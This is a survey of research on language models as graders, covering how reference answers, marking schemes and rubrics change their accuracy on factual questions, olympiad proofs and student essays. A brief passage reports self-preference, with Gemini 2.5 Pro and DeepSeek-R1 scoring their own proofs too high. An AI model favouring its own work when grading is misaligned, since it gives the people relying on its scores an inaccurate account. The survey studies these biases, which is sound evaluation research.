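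GPT-5's results are strong evidence against the broader claim, since its largest gap on any of the four question sets was 2.8 points. Extended reasoning may partly explain this, because it cut Qwen-3-30B's gap on science from 49.3 points to 13.8. But it made little difference to the 4-billion-parameter version (44.3 against 40.0), so reasoning is not enough on its own.

A different experiment suggests that newer models still have the problem. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), later revised to include GPT-5.2, gave models passages that agreed or disagreed with their parametric knowledge, then asked them multiple-choice questions. In one task, the prompt told the model to answer only from the passage. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible contradictory passages than with passages that matched its knowledge. This resembles the failure Lee and colleagues found,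 because the model's own knowledge interfered when it should have used only the text.

In another task, the model was told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 89.2% with agreeing passages, 71.8% with implausible contradictory ones, and 33.7% with plausible contradictory ones. This is the opposite failure, because the model followed the passage when it should have ignored it. A grader with this tendency would be more likely to accept an answer that matches a false reference.

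Sun and colleagues argue that stronger models may make biased grading worse, and they cite the second of these results in support. But that result shows too much reliance on the supplied text, whereas they worry that graders rely too much on their own knowledge. The 31-point drop is more relevant, but answering a question from a passage is a different task from checking whether a sentence gives the same answer as a short reference. When the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage, contradictions had little effect.

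Their only direct test of grading used GPT-4o on 50 answers. GPT-4o's kappa with the human annotators averaged 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans. In one disagreement, the question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference was "Yes". The answer was also yes, but it recommended sandpaper and motor oil, as the supplied passage did. GPT-4o had been prompted not to check facts and to allow false details if the main answer was right, but it rejected the answer as harmful. The reference was reasonable here, so GPT-4o's knowledge conflicted with the recommended remedies rather than the reference.

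The results from Lee and colleagues are therefore the better guide for grading. They show that at least one capable model can follow a false reference almost perfectly. Other current models may not, and GPT-5.2's results on passages are a reason to test each new grader.

### Where conflicts arise in practice

Conflicts should be uncommon when the references are sound. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, checked 30 verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash on ordinary factual questions with human-written references. All but one were correct; in that case, the grader ignored the reference and used its own knowledge to accept an answer.

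Outdated answer keys are a more serious source of conflict. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examined several factual benchmarks and found that between 24% and 64% of their time-sensitive questions had outdated answers by July 2025. This lowered newer models' scores more, because they gave the current answer more often. A grader that follows an outdated key rejects the current answer and accepts the old one. A grader that requires answers to match both the key and its own more recent knowledge rejects both. A grader that accepts either answer hides the error in the key. None of these rules gives a sound score, so the key must be corrected or a date added to the question.

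The opposite case arises when a fact changes after the grader's training. Suppose a country elects a new president and the benchmark's owners update the reference answer. A grader that requires answers to match its own knowledge will reject the new president's name, even though it is correct. Here the grader should follow the reference. The small gaps on fast-changing facts suggest that graders often do, perhaps because their knowledge of such facts is less firm.

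Some tests deliberately use false reference answers. One part of FaithEval, a benchmark that Lai and Huang describe, gives a model a text that contradicts real-world facts and rewards answers that follow the text. A grader that relies on its own knowledge would penalise those answers. Experiments that replace reference answers at random provide the most relevant evidence for such tests, because the answers the tests require can be as implausible as random replacements.

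Parametric knowledge can also distort scores when there is no reference answer. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied ratings of how persuasive a text is and attributed 88% of the failures to ratings inflated by the grader's prior beliefs. They found the same kind of bias in grading essays and debates.

Developers can check a factual grader by replacing a few dozen reference answers with wrong ones and using each to grade both a true answer and an answer that repeats the error. The answer that repeats the error is essential, because with true answers alone, GPT-4o would have seemed to follow the reference on about 85% of the science questions.

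## Olympiad proofs and the award of partial credit

In a mathematics olympiad, each proof earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, and many attempts are incomplete. A grader can reject an incomplete proof as soon as it finds one serious gap. To choose between 2 points and 4, it also has to judge how much of a full proof the attempt contains, which depends on the missing steps. Being able to solve the problem may not be enough, because the attempt may use a different method from the grader's own solution.

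A reference solution shows one complete route to a proof, and a marking scheme assigns points to each stage, so both can help a grader measure progress. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes a marking scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a root that isn't a real number. The scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position, 2 for deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row, and 2 for proving that this can't happen if all the roots are real and different. A proof that stops after showing the shared zero coefficient earns at most 3 of the 7 points. Without the scheme, a grader would have to work out for itself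 that the missing steps carry more than half of the credit.

### Blind grading of incomplete proofs

*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) tested how well Gemini 2.5 Pro grades proofs when it sees only the problem and the proof. The test used two collections of proofs that people had scored. The first came from MathArena, a platform that tests language models on mathematics, and contained proofs by twelve models for the 2025 USAMO and International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The researchers left out most of the proofs that had scored zero because there were so many. The second collection contained 90 proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro for problems on IMO shortlists. These were scored on four levels, which the researchers converted to the 7-point scale.

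The prompt described the scale in general terms, such as "minor progress" for 2 points and "substantial progress" for 4. On the contest proofs, the grader had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 2.32 points and a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.36. Giving every proof the average human score would have lowered the MAE to 1.87. But the grader ranked the proofs reasonably well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.63.

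The grader recognised complete proofs well, but most of its errors were on proofs that deserved low scores. It almost never gave fewer than 3 points, even to proofs that deserved none. It would have done well if the task had been only to separate correct proofs from incorrect ones.

### A reference, a marking scheme or both

Ma and colleagues measured the effects of references and marking schemes separately. Their dataset, ProofBench, has 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025. Three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each wrote a proof for every problem. Five people with experience of national olympiads or the Putnam, an American university competition, scored the 435 proofs. Two of them independently scored 41% of the proofs, and their scores differed by at most one point on 87.5% of these.

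Six models then graded the proofs under four conditions. The table shows the MAE in points out of 7.

| Grader | Neither | Reference only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

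The reference alone reduced the average error of the six graders by 0.33 points, and the marking scheme alone reduced it by 0.94. Kendall's rank correlation with the experts averaged 0.32 with neither, 0.41 with the reference and 0.47 with the scheme. The reference therefore gave about a third of the scheme's reduction in error but nearly two thirds of its improvement in ranking. A likely reason is that a full solution helps a grader see which of two attempts got further, but doesn't show how many points the extra progress is worth.

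Five of the six graders had a lower error with the scheme alone than with both the scheme and the reference, but the instructions also differed, so the reference may not have caused the higher error. Graders given only the scheme were told to follow it exactly, whereas those given both were told that the scheme was advisory and that they could give credit for other methods. Ma and colleagues also ran three of the graders with both documents and strict instructions. The errors were 1.10 for o3, 1.23 for Gemini and 1.27 for o4-mini, all slightly higher than with the scheme alone. So when the instructions are similarly strict, the reference seems to add little to a scheme that already lists its main steps.

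A marking scheme can't make up for a very weak grader. In an additional test, Llama 3.1 70B had an error of 3.9 points with neither a reference answer nor a marking scheme. With the scheme, the error was still 3.2 points because the model gave far too much credit.

Partial credit also matters when developers want to pick the best of several attempts. If every attempt is incomplete, a grader that only accepts or rejects proofs should reject them all, which leaves no basis for choosing the best one. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and let different graders choose one. The proofs chosen by an accept-or-reject grader averaged 2.48 points from human experts. Their best grader, ProofGrader, takes the median score from five runs of o3 with both documents. Its choices averaged 4.14, close to the 4.62 a perfect chooser would have averaged.

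### Too much credit for weak proofs

To find out where the extra information helped, Ma and colleagues compared the scores o3 gave with both documents to those it gave with neither. Without the documents, o3 gave weak proofs (those deserving 0 to 2 points) 1.7 points more on average and strong proofs (5 to 7 points) 0.8 points less. These differences appear to be measured from o3's own scores with both documents, not from the experts' scores. But o3's average score with both documents was almost the same as the experts', so 1.7 points is probably close to how much o3 overscored weak proofs without them.

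We would expect a grader that can't tell how far a proof has got to give scores that cluster in the middle. Having a reference answer and a rubric can make a much larger difference for other graders. On a set of proofs by two small models, where about 70% of the proofs deserved zero, DeepSeek-R1 had an error of 3.65 points with neither document and 0.75 with both.

The results also differed according to whether o3 could solve the problem. Without the documents, it gave 1.4 points more than with them on problems where its own proof had earned 2 points or fewer, and 0.9 points less where its proof had earned 5 or more. Ma and colleagues conclude that difficulty solving a problem directly impairs a grader's ability to judge progress on it. This would extend the solve-then-compare explanation from final answers to partial credit.

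The split is weak evidence for that conclusion, however. Problems that o3 can't solve are probably hard for the other models too, so most proofs of them will be weak, and o3 gives weak proofs too much credit anyway. A better test would compare o3's grades for equally weak proofs of problems it can and can't solve.

Some of the excess credit came from missing errors rather than misjudging progress. On one Putnam problem, o3 without the documents called a proof essentially correct and gave it 7 points. With the documents, it found that a key inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs with the largest grading disagreements and found that 80% were polished but had fundamental errors. Misjudged progress therefore explains the moderate grading errors better than the extreme ones.

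### Grading with a scheme the experts did not use

The experts scored ProofBench with the same marking schemes as the models, so part of the gain may come from the shared standard. Ma and colleagues tested this by giving o3 a different scheme with the same reference solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the original schemes from the reference solutions, although one of the paper's tables labels them "human". For the test, Gemini wrote a second set with the same prompt, and o3 wrote a third.

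| Information given to o3 | MAE | Kendall's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | 0.44 |
| Reference only | 1.33 | 0.48 |
| Reference and original scheme | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Reference and second Gemini scheme | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Reference and o3's scheme | 1.20 | 0.46 |

With the second set of Gemini schemes, o3 kept about 73% of the total reduction in error, but the schemes' contribution beyond that of the reference fell from 0.37 points to 0.17. Both sets came from the same model and prompt, so they should be about equally good. The original set most likely did better because the experts had used it. The ranking was no worse with the second set, which suggests that using the experts' scheme mainly helps a grader match how many points they give for each step.

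Even the 73% may be too high as an estimate of better judgement, because the experts also had the reference solutions. They could also consult an AI-written assessment of each proof, which may have moved some human scores closer to the models' scores.

### A rubric derived from known solutions

Mahdavi and colleagues avoided most of this problem by having the grader's own model write the rubric, which the human graders did not use. They collected many solutions to each problem from an online forum and had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade in five steps:

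1. Group the known solutions by similarity.
2. Find the group closest to the proof being graded, and use it as the reference.
3. Break the reference into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. Divide 7 points among the main ideas, with rules for partial credit within each.
5. Look for errors in the proof and for contradictions with the reference, then award points under the rubric.

To separate the effects, the researchers also tried a version that found the closest reference, skipped the third and fourth steps, and graded with the blind prompt plus that reference.

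| Information given | Contest MAE | Contest Spearman | Contest QWK | Shortlist MAE | Shortlist Spearman | Shortlist QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.32 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 1.76 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Closest reference | 2.27 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 1.58 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Closest reference and derived rubric | 1.49 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

On the contest proofs, the reference again mainly improved the ranking, accounting for 0.09 of the 0.12 gain in Spearman's correlation but only 0.05 of the 0.83-point drop in error. The rubric again mainly reduced the error. It also let the grader separate proofs that deserved 0 or 1 point from the rest, which it could not do when grading blind.

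The model wrote the rubric from the reference, so the rubric added no outside information about the problem. It probably helped because the model set the value of each step before reading the proof, instead of deciding afterwards how impressive an incomplete proof looked. The instructions for the last step also changed, which may have contributed. Extra computation is a less likely cause, because averaging repeated blind gradings did not consistently improve the results.

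Two refinements of the rubric each reduced the contest error a little further. Giving more points to ideas that are harder to think of lowered it to 1.33, and giving points for intermediate results, however they were reached, lowered it to 1.26. Combining the two raised the error to 1.50. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that they conflict, because the difficulty of an idea depends on the solution it belongs to, while an intermediate result may not depend on any particular solution.

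### Newer graders and deliberately flawed proofs

The most recent of these studies, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, finds a smaller and less regular gain. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems, choosing how many points the errors should cost under MathArena's marking schemes. Two experts scored the resulting 48 flawed proofs, with a QWK of 0.76 between them. The LLM graders received either both the reference and the marking scheme or neither, so the results don't separate their effects.

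The table shows ten of the 13 graders tested both ways, with scores averaged over 16 runs and bias in points out of 7.

| Grader | QWK with both | QWK blind | Bias with both | Bias blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 | 0.42 | −0.67 | −1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.43 | +0.44 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.65 | 0.52 | +0.23 | −0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | 0.48 | +0.98 | −0.63 |
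| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.55 | 0.40 | +1.17 | −0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.49 | 0.39 | +1.33 | +1.56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.43 | 0.53 | +1.50 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.32 | 0.48 | +1.83 | −0.10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.31 | 0.43 | +1.92 | −0.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.28 | +2.92 | +1.04 |

Even with both documents, no grader agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. On average, the documents raised QWK by only 0.06, and four graders did better without them. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that smaller graders give points for a line of the scheme when the proof only resembles what that line describes. These proofs would be especially likely to cause that mistake, because most of their text comes from a correct solution.

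Most blind graders were too harsh on the flawed USAMO proofs, whereas those on ProofBench were too generous. The difference between the proofs may explain this. ProofBench proofs earned about 2.4 points on average, and many had little merit, so a grader could easily give too much. The flawed USAMO proofs deserved about 4 points, and their arguments were largely sound. A blind grader that finds the inserted error has to guess how many points to deduct, and may deduct too many. Both results are consistent with blind graders lacking a measure of progress, since such a grader could err in either direction.

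The losses among smaller graders may not occur on other proofs. Ospanov and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-27B on ProofBench with its extended reasoning turned off, and its QWK was 0.80 with both documents and 0.49 with neither. In the same mode, the documents also raised its QWK on the flawed USAMO proofs, from −0.11 to 0.36. With only 48 proofs of six problems, differences of about 0.1 between graders mean little.

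This test does not include the strongest recent models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report on MathArena, gives GPT-5.5 a score of 98% on the 2026 USAMO. A grader that can solve nearly every problem should have less need for a reference answer. But it would still have to learn how many points an incomplete argument earns, because the writers of the marking scheme decide that.

### Errors that remain with a marking scheme

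ProofGrader scored 10.8% of proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. Ma and colleagues read 50 of the worst cases and found that the grader sometimes gave credit to a proof because its layout matched the marking scheme, even though its central claim was false. In other cases, it took points off twice for one mistake, or marked down a correct proof because the writer had first tried something that failed.

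A scheme doesn't remove self-preference either. Given both documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro on average scored its own proofs 1.42 points too high and o3's 0.09 points too low. DeepSeek-R1 also scored its own proofs too high, while o3 scored its own slightly too low.

A grading scheme also doesn't determine how serious an error is. In one case that Ospanov and colleagues describe, an index in a proof is off by one, which breaks the induction. The human score was 5, but the model grader treated this as a typographical error and gave 7 in nearly every run. Averaging more runs doesn't correct a grading mistake this consistent.

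Ospanov and colleagues instead had the model argue for each score from 0 to 7, then judge which argument was strongest. In this case, the arguments for 5 and 7 seemed equally good, and a tie-breaking rule chose the lower score, which was correct. Across the 48 proofs, Gemini 3 Pro's QWK was 0.63 with this method, compared with 0.45 for a majority vote of 16 ordinary runs. The method requires a reference solution and a marking scheme, because the model judges the arguments against them.

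### Marking schemes written by a model

Writing a good marking scheme takes expert time, so developers have an incentive to leave it to a model. Ma and colleagues report that, in a trial, two experts rated 35 of 36 schemes by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 2 or 3 on a scale of 0 to 3, and that experts judged about 85% of the final set reasonable and of high quality. The most serious complaint was that schemes often gave points for merely stating a lemma or formula, without proving it or showing why it mattered.

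MathArena's staff had more trouble when they used the same approach for the 2026 USAMO. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro each problem with several reference solutions and asked it for a detailed rubric. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, some drafts were so rigid that they excluded minor variations on valid methods, and the staff had to revise most of the drafts significantly. Small wording problems still misled the graders and were a major source of disagreement with the human scores.

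These problems arose even though MathArena used three models as graders (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), had them reconsider any large disagreement, and took the lowest score. The staff also reviewed every solution by hand.

The two experiences are compatible. ProofBench's experts treated each scheme as guidance and could overrule it when a proof took another route, so a rigid scheme did less damage to their scores than it would to those of an automated grader that follows it closely.

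### Credit for a different method

A marking scheme based on one solution can deny credit to a valid proof that works differently. An annotator commenting on ProofBench's schemes gave an example from another olympiad, where contestants had to prove a bound. The official scheme gave partial credit according to how strong a bound a contestant had proved. The AI-written scheme gave partial credit for steps of the official solution, so a contestant who proved a useful weaker bound by other means could get none.

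One remedy is to start with several solutions. Mahdavi and colleagues compare each proof with the closest known solution, which works if someone has already published a similar one. Ma and colleagues asked for a separate list of steps for each known approach, with credit for only the best-scoring list.

When a proof uses a method that nobody anticipated, the prompt can instruct the grader to match each step to the part of the scheme that does the same job. Suppose the problem is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every positive integer n. The reference proof factorises the expression into three consecutive integers, of which one must be a multiple of 3 and at least one must be even.

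A student instead uses induction. The expression is 0 when n = 1, and going from n to n + 1 increases it by 3n(n + 1). The student concludes that it is always a multiple of 3, and stops.

| Marking scheme | Step with the same role in the student's proof | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Write the expression as (n − 1)n(n + 1): 3 points | Write the increase as 3n(n + 1) | 3 |
| Show that one factor is a multiple of 3: 2 points | Show that every increase is a multiple of 3 | 2 |
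| Show that at least one factor is even: 2 points | Missing: n(n + 1) is always even | 0 |

The student earns 5 points, although a grader that followed the scheme literally could give 0. The matching takes judgement, so another grader might decide that finding the increase is easier than finding the factors and give 2 points for it.

Ma and colleagues compared this kind of instruction with one that required graders to follow the scheme strictly. All graders had both the reference and the scheme.

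| Grader | MAE, matching allowed | MAE, strict | Kendall, matching allowed | Kendall, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.23 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.27 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

All three graders ranked proofs better when they could match steps, but only o3's error also fell. The other two were already too generous, and strict instructions lowered the scores they gave. Ma and colleagues conclude that strong graders can apply a grading scheme flexibly, while weaker ones need firmer rules. This conclusion is tentative because the differences in error are small compared with the margins of error.

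These averages cover all proofs, most of which may follow the reference closely, so they are weak evidence of how graders treat unusual methods. The flawed USAMO proofs don't test this either, because each began as a copy of a reference solution. A direct test would have experts score complete and incomplete proofs that use methods missing from the scheme, then compare the graders' errors on them with their errors on conventional proofs of similar quality.

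## Student coursework and essays scored with rubrics of different detail

Coursework and essays leave more to the marker's discretion than proofs do. Teachers use rubrics, which run from one line to several pages, to record decisions such as how far a clear argument makes up for a missing fact, or how many grammatical errors a good essay may contain. Experiments on student writing show that rubrics often change how generously a language model marks, but longer rubrics are not reliably better than short ones.

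### A model answer with and without a rubric

In *Using Large Language Models for Automated Grading of Student Writing about Science*, Impey, Wenger and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 grade 120 answers, ten to each of 12 questions, from three free online courses on astronomy, astrobiology, and the history and philosophy of astronomy. The prompt always included an example answer by the instructor, so the study did not test grading without a reference answer. One version of the prompt had only that answer, a second added the instructor's rubric, and a third instead added a rubric that GPT-4 had written from the example answer and the breakdown of marks.

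GPT-4's marks differed significantly from the instructor's when it was given only the example answer (p < 0.001). The difference was not significant with either rubric (p = 1.00), and the researchers concluded that GPT-4 could produce grades comparable to an instructor's.

The correction for multiple tests can produce a p-value of 1.00 even when two sets of marks don't match perfectly. The researchers compared five sets of marks, which make ten pairs, so the correction multiplies each p-value by ten and caps the result at 1. Any original value of 0.1 or more therefore becomes 1.00.

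The test also detects only whether one grader tends to mark higher than another. A grader that gives half the students two marks too many and the rest two too few could pass it. On the history course, GPT-4 with the instructor's rubric marked 8 percentage points above the instructor on average, but the differences on individual answers had a spread of 22 points, or nearly one mark on a four-mark assignment.

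The tests on single questions show more plainly why a non-significant difference doesn't prove equality. On one history question, peer graders gave an average of 3.80 out of 4, while the instructor gave 2.40. The published p-value for this difference is 0.61, but by the paper's own error estimates the gap is nearly six times its standard error, so an ordinary test would have detected it easily. A test that misses a gap this large can't show that GPT-4 and the instructor agree. To show agreement, researchers would have to choose the largest acceptable difference in advance and then show that the true difference is very probably smaller.

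The direct comparison between prompts is better evidence that the rubric affected GPT-4's marks. Adding the instructor's rubric lowered GPT-4's average mark on all 12 questions, and the change was significant. Without the rubric, GPT-4's average mark was higher than the instructor's on 11 questions and equal on the other. The table shows how far GPT-4's question averages were from the instructor's, in marks. Each figure is a root mean square, the square root of the average squared difference.

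| Course | Example answer only | With instructor's rubric | With GPT-4's rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Astrobiology | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| History and philosophy | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

The table shows that a rubric corrected GPT-4's leniency on average, but it doesn't show that each student's mark became more accurate, because errors on individual students can cancel in these averages. GPT-4's own rubrics worked about as well as the instructor's, although they added little information to the example answer. Mahdavi and colleagues saw the same with rubrics that a model derived from known proofs. GPT-4 gave too much credit to one very long, rambling astrobiology answer that the instructor recognised as largely wrong, even when it had the example answer or the instructor's rubric.

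### Graded examples compared with rubrics

A teacher who has already marked some of the work can show a language model those marks instead of writing a rubric. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (Poličar, Curk and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on a bioinformatics course at the University of Ljubljana. Teaching assistants and six language models marked the same 670 answers to 36 written questions. Each question had a rubric of one to four criteria. One rubric gave half a point for each half of the correct answer and a quarter-point for a partial version, with a formula that stopped a complete answer from earning 1.25 points.

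With the rubric and up to ten graded examples, five of the six models agreed with the assistants on 85% to 90% of the criteria. The sixth, the small Llama 8B, agreed on 75%. With only the rubric, the models graded more strictly than the assistants, and with only the examples, they graded more leniently. With both, their marks fell in between and were closest to the assistants' on average, but most differences in accuracy between the three versions were not significant.

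A grader's strictness can change while its accuracy stays the same if one kind of error replaces another. Suppose a grader judges 100 criteria. With the rubric alone, it wrongly refuses credit on nine and wrongly gives it on three. With examples alone, it wrongly refuses credit on three and wrongly gives it on nine. It is right on 88 criteria both times, but students get credit for six too few criteria in the first case and six too many in the second.

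Examples alone worked well enough on simple questions but much less well on hard and open-ended ones. Poličar and colleagues suggest that answers to such questions vary too much for ten examples to cover. Their results probably overstate somewhat how well the rubrics worked, because the researchers had revised the rubrics' wording after comparing GPT-4o's marks with the assistants' on the same answers.

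Graded examples helped considerably more in *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (Zhao, Silva and Poulsen, 2025), where the prompt had no reference answer. GPT-4o marked short answers from three public datasets with no examples, five random examples, or the five examples most similar to the answer being marked. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points, then Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.

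| Dataset | No examples | Random examples | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (computer science) | 20.6; 0.64 | 14.9; 0.80 | 11.7; 0.88 |
| SAF (computer networks) | 26.8; 0.51 | 21.3; 0.72 | 18.6; 0.80 |
| SciEntsBank (science) | 31.8; 0.60 | 28.0; 0.70 | 25.2; 0.77 |

Adding the same number of marks to every score would not change these correlations, so the examples did more than show the model the usual mark. An example with full marks can serve as a reference answer, and an example very similar to the answer being graded nearly reveals the right score. This may be why examples helped here but did not improve the ranking of the physics essays. But the correlations pool many questions, so part of the rise could come from the model learning how generously the humans had marked each question.

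Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o grade student proofs by induction, which prove a statement for a first case and then show that each case implies the next. GPT-4o already had the five most similar graded proofs as examples. Adding a seven-item rubric, which covered steps such as identifying the first case and applying the induction assumption, significantly reduced its error on two of the four questions and made no detectable difference on the other two.

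### Short and long rubrics for essays

Official essay rubrics often describe each score level in a full paragraph. *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2025) tested whether graders need that detail, using 12,100 essays from TOEFL11, written by people taking an English test for non-native speakers. Experts had rated each essay low, medium or high. Four models scored the essays with the official 375-word rubric, with a 78-word version, or with only an instruction to rate the response from 0 to 5. The short rubric gave each level one line, such as "Covers the topic but lacks depth or clarity" for a 3.

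Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 70B agreed with the experts slightly better with the full rubric than with the short one, but the difference in quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was less than 0.01 and was statistically significant only because there were so many essays. GPT-4o-mini showed no significant difference between the two rubrics. All three models agreed with the experts significantly better with either rubric than with none.

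Gemini 1.5 Flash did best with no rubric, worse with the short one and worst with the full one. Its scores rose as the rubric grew longer, which moved them further from the experts' scores. Yoshida suggests that long prompts may have weakened the model's ability to follow instructions, but a general failure to follow instructions would not obviously raise scores. A longer rubric may simply make it easier to match an essay to a generous description, because it contains more descriptive text.

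Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, tested newer models on TOEFL11 and on 179 essays from ASAP, a collection of essays by American school students. They report separate scores for a prompt with almost no rubric, a single line telling the grader to rate the response from 1 to 6 on its content. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement between graders, was around 0.6, compared with the 0.8 to 0.9 that Yoshida cites as typical between experts. The paper doesn't name the model behind these QWKs.

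| Rubric | TOEFL11 | ASAP |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Simplified | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Official | 0.58 | 0.26 |

On TOEFL11 the three versions performed almost equally well, so removing the rubric lowered performance only slightly. On ASAP the grader did worse without a rubric, but the simplified rubric again did at least as well as the official one. The rubric's effect on TOEFL11 may be larger than it appears because the scale groups scores together, so an essay given a 5 instead of a 4 is still rated "high".

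### One overall score and several separate scores

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found that the value of a detailed rubric depended on what the grader had to score. They used almost 40,000 essays from three collections. ASAP 2.0 has one overall score per essay, ELLIPSE has six scores for qualities such as cohesion and grammar, and DREsS has three. A "keywords" prompt named the qualities and the scale, or for ASAP 2.0 only the scale. A "guidelines" prompt added the full description of each score level. The table shows QWK and bias; a negative bias means the model graded too harshly.

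| Essays | Grader | QWK, keywords | QWK, guidelines | Bias, keywords | Bias, guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.373 | 0.463 | −0.66 | −0.44 |
| ASAP 2.0 | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.533 | 0.601 | −0.39 | −0.05 |
| ASAP 2.0 | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.496 | 0.592 | −0.62 | −0.34 |
| ELLIPSE | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.184 | 0.173 | −1.04 | −1.16 |
| ELLIPSE | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.321 | 0.235 | −0.66 | −0.83 |
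| ELLIPSE | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.201 | 0.214 | −1.06 | −1.04 |
| DREsS | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.267 | 0.216 | −0.64 | −0.85 |
| DREsS | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.414 | 0.394 | −0.19 | −0.34 |
| DREsS | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.371 | 0.342 | −0.39 | −0.60 |

All five models tested (three Llama models, GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B) did better with the guidelines when giving an overall score. When giving separate scores for different qualities, all five did worse with the guidelines on DREsS, while on ELLIPSE two did worse, two did slightly better and one did not change. Kucia and colleagues think that long descriptions of several qualities interfere with one another in the prompt. They did not test this by varying the number of qualities within one collection, and the collections also differ in their writers and markers.

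Comparing QWK with the bias columns shows that, in all 15 combinations of model and collection, QWK rose or stayed the same when the guidelines brought the model's average closer to the human average and fell when they moved it further away. A simpler explanation may therefore be that much of what the guidelines changed was severity, which QWK penalises, rather than the models' ability to tell good essays from bad ones.

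The models penalized language errors much more than human markers did. With keywords, Llama 70B scored grammar on ELLIPSE 1.04 points below the human average on a five-point scale, but cohesion only 0.12 below. With the detailed guidelines, its cohesion scores fell too, to 0.55 below the human average. Five human-scored essays were usually enough to detect such a bias on ELLIPSE, so a school could estimate the offset from a modest sample and add it back. But the models also generally used less of the scale than the humans did, and adding the offset would not widen their range of scores.

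### Examples, context and separate calls

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) uses Kendall's correlation to measure how several rubric changes affect agreement between human and model graders. This correlation compares how graders rank responses, regardless of how harshly they score. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored essays from three ASAP writing tasks, both overall and on separate qualities. The models also judged how well AI-written responses followed instructions, using either one overall score or a list of yes-or-no questions.

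The table shows the change in Kendall's correlation with human scores. The first essay row averages the three writing tasks, and the other two average 13 separate quality scores.

| Change to the rubric | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Essays: 3 examples instead of 10 to 18 | −0.014 | +0.003 |
| Essays: a separate call for each quality | +0.003 | +0.028 |
| Essays: examples and context added to separate calls | +0.052 | −0.005 |
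| Instructions: 3 examples added for the overall score | +0.049 | +0.108 |
| Instructions: a separate call for each question | +0.297 | +0.279 |
| Instructions: examples and context added to separate calls | +0.007 | −0.019 |

Asking the yes-or-no questions one at a time had by far the largest effect. When all the questions were in one call, both models answered "yes" too readily, and their correlation with the humans was only about 0.17. Huynh and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, in which an early impression of the response affects the later answers. Separate calls cost more, but they prevent one answer from influencing the next.

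On essays, the same change made little difference. It helped Llama on 12 of the 13 scores, by 0.06 at most, while for GPT-4o the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Examples and context helped GPT-4o on all 13 scores, most on the first writing task, where the correlation for word choice rose from 0.452 to 0.554. They made no difference for Llama on average. The researchers added the examples and context together, so these results don't separate their effects. The gains from examples on the overall instruction score looked large but were not statistically significant.

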